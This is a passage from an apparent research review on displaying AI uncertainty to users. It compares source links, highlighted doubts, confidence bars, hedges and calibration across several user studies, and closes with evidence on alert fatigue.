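When the assistant was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. The people who opened sources may already have been more careful, so the links probably don't explain the whole difference. Even they usually gave the wrong answer, although the researchers had found the linked pages relevant and mostly accurate. Perhaps they missed the relevant fact or didn't look for it.

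Links can also reassure people who don't open them. After wrong answers, people were more confident when there were links (5.4 out of 7) than when there were no links or explanations (4.9). Some participants said that just having sources made an answer more credible. Bare source icons, like those in the 5,151-person experiment, could have the same effect.

This becomes a problem when a source doesn't support the answer. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park cite research in which about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations didn't support its answers. In a 2025 pilot experiment with only six people, they attached a supporting link to half of the answers and a working but unrelated link to the rest. They also began half of the answers with "I'm not sure".

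The hedge led people to open the source for 70% of answers, up from 30%. When they opened it, they accepted 58% of answers with a supporting link and 16% of those with an unrelated one. If this result holds in larger studies, a hedge and a link would work well together, because the hedge gives readers a reason to check the source that the link provides.

The pilot is too small to establish that. Its figures also imply that people who didn't open the source accepted nearly all the answers with an unrelated link but only about 62% of those with a supporting link, which is puzzling because they should have been unable to tell the two apart. Sohn and colleagues don't report acceptance separately for right and wrong answers. This matters because an unrelated link is a good reason to keep looking, but the answer may still be correct.

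Showing the evidence next to the answer saves people from following a link. The fact-checking tool in *Show me the evidence* kept two documents one click away in the same window. Some of the 208 participants also saw an argument for the AI's verdict, others saw an explanation of its uncertainty, and a third group saw only the verdict and a certainty score. To write the explanation of uncertainty, a program first found passages that agreed or conflicted with each other or with the claim. A language model then described how these passages affected its certainty.

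Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source, whichever version they saw and whether the AI was right or wrong. Those who also had an explanation used the documents less, but went back to them when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. In an early trial, people concentrated so much on the documents that they ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the task so that participants had to decide whether to use the AI's verdict, and added a five-minute limit. The evidence is self-reported and concerns short documents that the researchers selected, so people may show less interest in a long web page.

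### A list of specific doubts

In U-Lens, the reading tool by Mei and colleagues, selecting highlighted text in an answer opens a card that describes the possible error and the evidence that would help confirm or rule it out. The card also recommends an action, such as searching the web or asking another model.

In the comparison with sentence labels, the 18 participants wasted fewer of their five checks, finished sooner, and wrote better notes for their imaginary teammate.

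| | U-Lens | Sentence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected items that contained an error | 92% | 50% |
| Checks wasted on text without an error, out of 5 | 0.13 | 1.75 |
| Total time | 22.3 min | 28.8 min |
| Correct judgments after checking | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0 to 5) | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Quality of the reasons given for each judgment (0 to 5) | 4.3 | 4.1 |

All the differences are statistically significant except those in correct judgments and in the quality of people's reasons. Some of the averages fit 16 participants better than 18. If there were 16, people wasted 2 of 80 checks with U-Lens and 28 of 80 with the labels.

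The 92% is surprisingly high given how U-Lens chooses what to flag as doubtful. It assesses words, sentences and longer passages with a statistical model based on six signals that describe the text's length and how uncertain its tokens were. It separately uses a language model to look for statements that seem to conflict. U-Lens then ranks the results and hides those below a threshold that the reader can adjust.

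In tests on 30 other answers, 19% of the pieces of text lacked support, and the statistical model's AUROC was 0.73. If the scores of supported and unsupported pieces followed bell curves of equal width, fewer than half of the top five pieces in a typical answer would be unsupported. Of the top 12, about as many as one participant saw listed, a little over a third would be unsupported.

Several things could have raised the figure in the experiment. Mei and colleagues chose the 12 answers partly by their number of errors and left out those that were almost flawless. A long highlighted passage may count as containing an error if any part of it is wrong. Participants may also have skipped doubts that seemed unlikely. The paper doesn't report what share of all the listed doubts pointed to real errors, so it is unclear how well the list would work on ordinary answers.

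U-Lens also had a better signal in the comparison, because the labels used only whole-sentence scores, which had an AUROC of 0.65. A ranked list of specific phrases might have saved much of the time even without reasons.

Participants did value the reasons. Seventeen of the 18 said the card helped them see what was in question, and nine said it changed or increased their suspicion. One reason was that a location might have been confused with another. None of the statistical model's six signals is about locations, so this reason is a plausible guess about the error and doesn't faithfully explain why the model was uncertain. Such a guess can still be useful if it leads to a good search, and ten people said that U-Lens helped them decide what to ask a model or look for on a web page.

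People also decided for themselves how to check answers. They chose the recommended action in 43 of 90 checks. One person avoided asking the model that had written the answer because it might "force an explanation that it is correct".

Eight participants said the cards contained too much information or were repetitive. Six worried that moving from one doubt to the next would interrupt their reading and weaken their understanding of the whole answer. Those interruptions may be acceptable for someone who only needs to correct a few facts, but probably not for a student trying to learn the subject.

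## Which form works best when they are tested side by side?

No form has yet proved best. Results from separate experiments are hard to compare because the people, the questions and the consequences of an error all differ. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* found three studies of certainty, and each varied something different. One changed the wording of the answer, another changed a numerical score, and the third showed clearly right and clearly wrong answers with and without an expression of confidence. A fair test gives similar people the same answers and changes only how uncertainty is expressed. Few experiments come close to that, and most that do found small differences.

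### A bar, a diagram or coloured words

Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether spironolactone is approved in the US to treat acne (it isn't). GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had written the answers in advance, and four of the eight were wrong. Everyone read the same text and could open linked sources or search the web before deciding. Most participants had a university degree, and none worked in medicine.

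Each of four groups had 48 people. One saw only the answer, and the others also saw one of these signals:

- **Bar:** a red bar under the answer, with a percentage of uncertainty for the whole answer.
- **Scored steps:** a diagram of the answer's main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty score.
- **Coloured words:** a red background on uncertain words. Readers could change the threshold for colouring, or point at a word to see its score.

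| | No signal | Bar | Scored steps | Coloured words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Agreement when the AI was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Said they relied on the AI's answer | 67.5% | 64.7% | 74.3% | 63.5% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.58 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 3.62 |
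| Confidence in their own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Coloured words significantly raised agreement with the AI, by about 6 points on both right and wrong answers. They seem to have made people more willing to accept whatever the AI had written, so accuracy didn't improve. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest the colours reassured readers about the rest of the text. That would fit with how the programmers took a lack of highlights to mean the code was fine.

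The diagram with scored steps hardly changed agreement, but it reduced checking. People who saw it clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people with no signal, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They may have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. One participant skipped checking because "the AI tool summarized all key information". The scores may not be the cause, though, because the diagram also set out arguments for and against the answer, and Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that explanations alone can discourage checking.

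Less checking did no measurable harm here. Some of the links were broken or irrelevant, so clicking them couldn't have helped much. People with the diagram also searched the web more often when the AI was wrong (33.9%) than when it was right (15.7%). Since 33.9% is close to the average for people with no signal, most of the searches that people with the diagram skipped may have been unnecessary.

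The bar made people less confident in their own answers, as the diagram did, but it had no significant effect on agreement or checking.

### A useful bar that didn't help

The bar separated right answers from wrong ones well, so it should have helped. Screenshots in the paper's appendix show its reading for seven of the eight answers.

| Answer | Uncertainty shown |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 87%, 75%, 55%, 42% |
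| Right | 52%, 21%, 7% |

In 11 of the 12 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. Seven answers are far too few to judge the method in general, but they are nearly all the answers these people saw. On a yes-or-no question, an uncertainty above 50% implies that the opposite answer is more likely to be right. A reader who applied that rule would have got five of the seven right (71%) without looking anything up. People who saw the bar answered 61.7% of the eight questions correctly, slightly less than people with no signal.

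Villavicencio and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of improvement: models often overstate their confidence, and the questions were hard. Overconfidence explains little of the result for the bar, which showed an average confidence of only 35% for the four wrong answers. More likely, people didn't know what to do with the number. One complained, "I did not understand how the certainty was determined." Another said that at around 50% they "had to really dig" to check the answer, so they used the score as a prompt to investigate and not as the chance that the answer was right. That works only if the investigation succeeds, and one participant who reported careful web searches and high confidence got half of the questions wrong.

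### How firm these results are

The percentages above are the statistical model's estimates from the paper's text, and some differ from the figures in its table. Agreement with wrong answers among people with no signal is 51.7% in the text but 47.2% in the table. By the table's figures, coloured words raised agreement with wrong answers by about 11 points instead of 6.

The link-clicking figures are even less consistent. The text gives 31.8% for people with the diagram, then 11.8% for right answers and 20.4% for wrong ones, which can't average to 31.8%. One range in the table goes above 100%, so the table may count clicks instead of the share of questions on which people clicked. All versions of the figures show less clicking with the diagram, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

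The paper also reports contradictory results on confidence in the AI. In its main analysis, confidence was slightly lower with the diagram (3.44) than with no signal (3.58). In a later, exploratory analysis, confidence was higher with the diagram (3.52 against 3.24), and the paper concludes from this that the diagram made the AI seem more trustworthy. That conclusion needs to be tested in a new experiment.

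The study compared each of three signals with no signal on ten measures, which made about 30 comparisons. Six were significant, and chance alone would produce one or two. The increase in agreement when readers saw coloured words is one of the less certain results, because its range of plausible values (68% to 78%) overlaps the range for no signal (63% to 72%).

The study could also have missed a modest gain in accuracy, because the researchers chose the number of participants to detect a doubling of the odds, which here would mean a rise from about 66% to 79%. It had no group without AI answers, so it can't show how much of the agreement was coincidence.

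### The form and the signal changed together

Even with perfect data, the experiment couldn't show whether colour, a bar or a diagram is the better form, because each used a different measurement of confidence:

- The bar showed a number that the model stated for its whole answer.
- The diagram showed numbers that the model stated for each argument, which the researchers then adjusted with a published method.
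- The colours showed token probabilities, which also reflect uncertainty about wording.

If coloured words misled people, the cause may be the token probabilities rather than the colour. The same red background might have worked well if it had marked the one false claim in each answer, and a bar based on averaged token probabilities might have done worse than the bar these people saw.

Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately varied the measurement method with the level of detail. They argue that each level needs its own method in practice, and that using a single method would handicap some of the displays. The study can therefore help a designer choose between ready-made packages of display and method, but it doesn't show which part of a package to change. The researchers also reviewed the answers to remove obvious conflicts, such as a low score on the bar beside high scores on every step,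 but there is no exact way to match the redness of 150 separate words to a single percentage.

Other experiments kept the form the same but changed the measurement behind it, and found clear effects. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' study, programmers changed much more of the highlighted code when the colour marked likely edits instead of improbable tokens. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) compared well-calibrated and badly calibrated confidence. People were more likely to accept advice given with high confidence, even when it was wrong, and low or badly calibrated confidence led them to reject more good advice. They also found the AI more useful when its confidence was well calibrated. A form's poor result may therefore be due more to the scores it displays than to its appearance.

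### Highlights against a reminder and a withheld answer

Bo and colleagues compared highlights with two other ways to discourage overreliance. One put the same reminder to verify the information under every answer. The other withheld the conclusion, so the AI argued for an option without naming it or set out a calculation without the final step. A control group saw plain advice. Besides answering the two logic questions, participants estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars, again once before the advice and once after.

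The table covers the logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the AI's advice. The last two rows show how often people would choose correctly between their own answer and the AI's, calculated from the rates above them.

| | Plain advice | Reminder | Highlights | Conclusion withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Resisted wrong advice | 44% | 56% | 62% | 63% |
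| Correct choices if 50% of the advice is right | 55.0% | 63.5% | 57.0% | 60.5% |
| Correct choices if 90% of the advice is right | 63.8% | 69.5% | 53.0% | 58.5% |

At these rates, highlights would help only if less than about 56% of the advice were right. AI advice is usually right more often than that, although people may disagree with it mainly when it is wrong. But the drop from 66% to 52% was not statistically significant, so the true harm from the highlights could be much smaller.

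The reminder did best, although it did not indicate which answers to doubt. It also took people little extra time, while withholding the conclusion slowed them down. But in the estimation task, the reminder did not significantly improve the ratio of good to bad advice that people followed, and Bo and colleagues suspect that people would learn to ignore a message that never changes.

None of the three additions significantly changed people's final accuracy on the logic questions. Across all groups, people were right 36.0% of the time before the advice and 46.1% after it. They would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen whichever was right, their own first answer or the advice.

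The jars give clearer evidence that highlights can make people reject good advice. Here people could move part of the way towards the AI's number, which the researchers measured as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 300, sees the AI's estimate of 500 and settles on 450 has given the advice a weight of 150/200, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely.

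When the AI's advice was better than their first guess, 47% of people with plain advice adopted it almost completely, compared with 30% of people with highlights, a significant drop. Resistance to worse advice rose from 68% to 77% with highlights, which was at the edge of significance. Highlights made almost no difference to how many people moved at least partly towards good advice (93% against 91%). Moving only partly can be reasonable when the person's guess and the AI's are both rough, and average errors didn't differ significantly between the groups.

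When the conclusion was withheld, the share of people who moved at all towards better advice fell from 91% to 67%, perhaps because some didn't want to finish the calculation themselves.

The two studies found different effects from coloured tokens, which increased agreement with the AI on the medical questions but made people more cautious on the logic and jar questions. Differences in procedure may explain this. Bo and colleagues had people answer first and counted only cases where that answer conflicted with the AI's. They also fixed the thresholds for colouring and told people not to use outside sources. Participants in the medical study did not give an answer first, and they could raise the threshold until most of the red disappeared.

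### Numbers against words and colours

Researchers can separate the effect of form from the effect of how confidence is measured by setting the confidence level themselves and showing it in several forms. Warren and colleagues did this in an experiment with 5,151 people, who trusted labels slightly more than percentages but judged the answers about equally accurate with either.

Kellij and Kerstholt (2025), in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, compared giving a chatbot's reliability as a percentage with giving the same percentage and colouring the text by certainty. Their 606 Dutch-speaking participants watched a two-minute video of a first responder asking a chatbot about an emergency in a building. Some learned nothing about its reliability beforehand, and others learned that it was about 75% correct. A third set learned this too, and also saw dark blue text for information with about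 75% certainty and light blue for about 25%. Average trust was between 4.7 and 5.0 out of 7 in every group, with no significant differences.

Many participants missed or forgot the information about the chatbot's reliability. When asked afterwards whether they had received any, only about half of those who had seen the number said yes, compared with about 60% of those who had seen both the number and the colours. The colours may therefore have made the information a little more memorable. About one in six people who had received no such information also said yes.

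The 75% reliability figure also gave people little reason to change their minds, since those who had received no information guessed that the chatbot was 68% to 69% reliable. A figure of 40% would have been a better test. Trust is also a poor measure of the colours' value, since they are meant to separate reliable statements from doubtful ones, and that need not change trust in the chatbot as a whole.

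The largest practical difference between displays was in Mei and colleagues' study of U-Lens, where ranked highlights with reasons led to far fewer wasted checks than sentence labels. Even there, the highlights also had a somewhat better uncertainty signal, so the display may not account for the whole difference.

| Study | Signal | Forms compared | Task | Agreement | Checking | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
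| Villavicencio and colleagues | A different measurement for each form | No signal, bar, scored steps, coloured words | Eight medical questions | Higher with coloured words | Less with scored steps | No significant difference |
| Bo and colleagues | Token probabilities for highlights, none for the others | Plain advice, reminder, highlights, withheld conclusion | Two logic questions and two estimates | Highlights: less with wrong advice (logic), less full adoption of good advice (estimates) | Outside sources not allowed | No significant difference |
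| Warren and colleagues | High or low confidence, set by the researchers | Label, bubble, percentage, wording with sources | Rating one screenshot | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Kellij and Kerstholt | Reliability set by the researchers | No information, number, number with colours | Judging a chatbot in a video | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Mei and colleagues | One predictor, applied to phrases or sentences | Ranked highlights with reasons, sentence labels | Five checks on a long answer | Not measured | Fewer wasted checks with ranked highlights | No significant difference in judgments after checking |

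## What does a wrong or misplaced warning do?

Any warning based on current confidence signals will miss some errors and flag some correct answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested how much the placement of a warning matters. One group saw hedges that the researchers had placed only on errors, and another saw hedges that depended on the model's own uncertainty.

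### An AI partner in a puzzle

The hedges appeared in recorded conversations in which a person and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, rebuilt a pattern of four puzzle pieces. Only the person could see the pattern. The model chose from 24 pieces, many of them alike, and the person couldn't see which one it had placed. "The pink spiral piece" might fit two pieces, but the model often described its choice vaguely or just repeated the instruction.

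Poelitz and colleagues asked 210 people in the UK, in five groups of 41 to 43, to judge the model's moves from the person's side of the conversation. Participants could accept each move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. Only about 36% of the moves were right.

| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 79.0% | 78.3% |
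| Original messages and the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |
| Precise description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |

With the original messages, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description let them compare the chosen piece with the one they wanted, which cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points with almost no downside. Adding the researchers' hedges cut it by another 21 points. People who saw these hedges judged the moves about as well as people who could see the board.

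The researchers hedged about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. No chatbot could do this, because it would have to identify which of its moves were wrong.

### Hedges based on the model's uncertainty

For the more realistic version, Poelitz and colleagues asked the model separately how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the intended one. They calculated the entropy of these probabilities and added a hedge when it exceeded 1.34 nats, a threshold that flags about half of the recorded moves.

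Of the 42 moves hedged in this way, 29 (69%) were wrong. The hedges were hardly better than chance, since about 64% of all the moves in the study were wrong. The model's stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.65 over all the recorded moves but only 0.5 on the moves in the study.

| Type of move | Accepted with description only | Accepted with hedges based on the model's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
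| Wrong, hedged | 57% | 41% |
| Right, hedged | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong, not hedged | 56% | 62% |
| Right, not hedged | 69% | 72% |

The misplaced hedges had the largest effect. People had accepted most of these right moves when they saw only the description, so acceptance had more room to fall. But this result comes from 13 moves, and the researchers present it only as a description of the data. The 16-point drop on wrong moves was not statistically significant (p = 0.22).

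Tests with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 suggest that the hedges missed so many errors because the models were often confident when they were wrong. When the researchers made the instructions vaguer, entropy rose clearly. When they added pieces that looked like the right one, accuracy fell by 12 to 25 points per step, but entropy hardly changed. The model often gave most of the probability to one of the look-alikes instead of dividing it among them.

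### Counting gains and losses

Suppose the model's uncertainty triggers 100 hedges, 69 on wrong moves and 31 on right ones. The hedges would reduce the number of wrong moves people accept from 39 (69 × 0.57) to 28 (69 × 0.41), a drop of 11. But they would also reduce the number of right moves people accept from 27 to 15, a drop of 12.

Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how many hedges are correct and on what each mistake costs. Let q be the share of hedges that fall on wrong moves, W the cost of accepting a wrong move and R the cost of rejecting a right one. The average benefit per hedge is

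q × 0.16 × W − (1 − q) × 0.38 × R

where 0.16 and 0.38 are the drops in acceptance from the experiment. If both mistakes cost the same, the hedges are worthwhile only when q is above about 70%.

| Share of hedges on wrong moves | Wrong moves avoided per 100 hedges | Right moves lost | Hedges are worthwhile if W is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 6 | 24 | 3.9 × R |
| 50% | 8 | 19 | 2.4 × R |
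| 69% | 11 | 12 | 1.1 × R |
| 80% | 13 | 8 | 0.6 × R |
| 90% | 14 | 4 | 0.3 × R |

The upper rows are the most realistic. Poelitz and colleagues calculated what would happen if each model hedged whenever its entropy was at or above that model's median. Across the three models, 38% to 53% of the hedges would fall on wrong moves. The table assumes that people react to each hedge in the same way however often hedges are correct, which may not hold once people have some experience with the hedges.

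Losing a right move was also less serious in this study than it sounds. People who saw the model's hedges accepted moves 9 percentage points less often overall than people who saw only the description. They undid moves about equally often, but asked for explanations or gave more specific instructions 10 points more often. A misplaced hedge therefore usually led only to an extra exchange of messages.

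The same is true of readers who can look things up. In the earlier example, an error wastes 20 minutes and a check takes 2. If people check every answer they would otherwise have accepted, and the checks always find the errors, 100 hedges that are 69% correct save 220 minutes and require about 46 minutes of checking. Even at 38%, they save about 120 minutes and require about 60. A rather inaccurate warning can be useful when checking is quick, but harmful when people can only accept an answer or discard it.

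False alarms also become more common as models improve, unless the signal improves too. With GPT-5.5, which chose the wrong piece in a third of its moves when it saw images of the pieces, the median rule flagged 68% of wrong moves and 41% of right ones. That made 45% of its flags correct. If the model were wrong only 10% of the time and the rule flagged the same proportions, 16% of the flags would be correct:

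(0.10 × 0.68) / (0.10 × 0.68 + 0.90 × 0.41) ≈ 0.16

By the formula above, the hedges would then be worthwhile only if accepting an error did at least about 13 times as much harm as rejecting a correct move.

### Trust after a misleading score

A misleading score can also affect how people treat later answers. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, trust fell most after a wrong answer shown with high confidence, but each participant saw only one answer. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) followed people's trust over 60 questions. Participants saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence score, decided whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on their decision. They then learned the result. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

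One group saw confidence scores that matched the AI's accuracy reasonably well throughout. Another group saw ten answers with scores like these, then five wrong answers with scores of 70% or more, then 45 more answers like the first ten. The five confident errors reduced the average bet from 7 cents to 5. People who saw them also judged the AI's answers less accurately, with 78% of their decisions correct compared with 89% in the other group.

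In a follow-up that varied the number of confident errors, a single error had no significant effect. After five errors, bets didn't recover by the end of the session, averaging 5.4 cents up to the 40th question and 5.3 cents after it. People's judgment recovered better than their willingness to bet. In the group with nine confident errors, the share of correct decisions rose from 72% to 84% over the same two periods.

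Another group saw five false alarms, which were right answers with low confidence scores. Their bets fell much less than bets did after confident errors, but they later earned almost as little. They gained 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 after confident errors and 5.2 with no misleading scores. Measuring only trust would have made the false alarms look fairly harmless.

Distrust also spread from one topic to the other. When the misleading scores appeared on only one kind of question, mathematics or trivia, bets fell by about 0.9 cents on that kind and 0.5 cents on the other.

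The sessions lasted about seven minutes on average, and the confident errors came one after another. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that people often use real systems in bursts, and the gaps between uses may weaken strong feelings of trust or distrust.

### Can people learn to correct the score?

People who discover that an AI's confidence is too high could take it less seriously, but such mismatches are hard to notice without feedback. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, some participants relied less on the uncertainty scores after noticing that the scores didn't match the quality of the answers.

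In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people identified cities in photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Only 29% of people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised that its confidence was wrong. The AI's advice raised accuracy by 11.9 points when its average confidence matched its accuracy, but by only 6.5 points when its confidence was too low and 7.2 when it was too high. A ten-point error in average confidence therefore reduced the benefit by about 40% to 45%.

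In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers disclosed whether the AI was over- or underconfident and gave feedback on every practice question. About three quarters of people with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. They followed the overconfident AI's wrong advice less often but also rejected more of its good advice, so their results didn't improve significantly.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, found that people can learn to correct an AI's confidence score when the score is easy to learn from. Their 200 participants watched moving dots for a second, saw the AI's answer about which colour was more common and its confidence score, and judged whether the answer was right. There were equal numbers of each colour, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. Participants learned the result after each of 50 rounds.

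| AI's confidence | Correct judgments, first 10 rounds | Correct judgments, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula that converts the AI's stated confidence, c, into the person's own estimate, v:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

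Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. When c is 50%, the last term is zero, so v depends only on b. At the start, people treated a stated 50% as about 65%. After 50 rounds with the overconfident AI, the average b implied that they treated it as about 13%.

After each round, the formula adjusts b and w according to the difference between the person's estimate and the result. Chatbot users usually don't see a result, so b and w can't be adjusted this way. The confidence scores were also unusually informative, since an ideal observer using them could have correctly judged 97% of the AI's answers. Even with constant feedback, 44% of people in the reversed condition failed to learn the pattern, compared with less than 15% in each of the other conditions.

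This kind of learning can correct a score that is consistently too high or too low, but it can't make up for a score that doesn't distinguish well between right and wrong answers. The model's scores had this problem on the puzzle moves that people judged.

Readers may also give more weight to an AI's track record than to its confidence. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022), 1,224 people made 40 predictions about whether speed daters would want to meet again. Halfway through, they learned that the model had been right on either 55% or 95% of the first 20. From then on, people with the more accurate model switched to its predictions much more often. Higher confidence scores made people believe the predictions were more accurate, but didn't make them follow the predictions more often.

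A record of 20 predictions is weak evidence of a model's accuracy, because a model that is right 80% of the time could easily get anywhere from 13 to 19 of them right. However, the experiment doesn't show that people ignore differences in confidence between answers, because each person saw either only confidence scores above 80% or only scores between 50% and 80%.

### When warnings become too frequent

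The experiments on bets, dots and speed dating typically took 7 to 17 minutes, so they can't show what happens after weeks of warnings, including whether people's responses gradually weaken with repetition, which psychologists call *habituation*. The long-term evidence comes mainly from medical and security software, not chatbots.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. Their software displayed reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. For each extra reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. They also accepted fewer when a larger share were repeats for the same patient.

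At that rate, adding reminders soon stops being useful. Suppose clinicians accept 30% of reminders when they see one per visit.

| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Number accepted per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 21% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 7% | 0.36 |

The fourth reminder lowers the total number that clinicians accept, but this calculation assumes that the extra reminders cause the drop. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians who received different numbers of reminders, and those who received more may also have had more complicated patients. The analysis partly adjusted for this.

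The number of reminders seemed to matter more than how long clinicians had been seeing them. Acceptance of six new reminders did not steadily decline in the months after their introduction. But Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. A chatbot should mark fewer claims if the main problem is overload, but changing the appearance of the warning might help more if the problem is habituation.

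Habituation can also carry over from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment in which people who had grown used to ordinary notifications paid less attention to security warnings. Making the warnings look different, or requiring a different action to dismiss them, reduced the effect. By analogy, if a chatbot puts a polite "I think" in every reply, readers may learn to overlook the phrase when it expresses real doubt, but these experiments did not test hedges.

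Medicine has not solved the problem of frequent alerts. A 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, calls alert fatigue the central challenge for clinical decision support software. It cites a study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. That study relied partly on self-reports and compared different nurses at a single point in time, so it doesn't show that the alerts caused the difference. Proposed remedies include ranking alerts by severity and suppressing those that a particular doctor usually ignores, but the evidence for them comes from single-site studies.

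Few researchers have followed people's reactions to uncertainty displays over longer periods. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen and Sadeh (2024) followed 51 gig drivers who used an AI tool to plan their working hours. The tool showed uncertainty about the results of its recommendations at different levels of detail. In interviews, the drivers described very different experiences, and Chen and Sadeh concluded that such tools need to adjust each user's expectations instead of using one general design.
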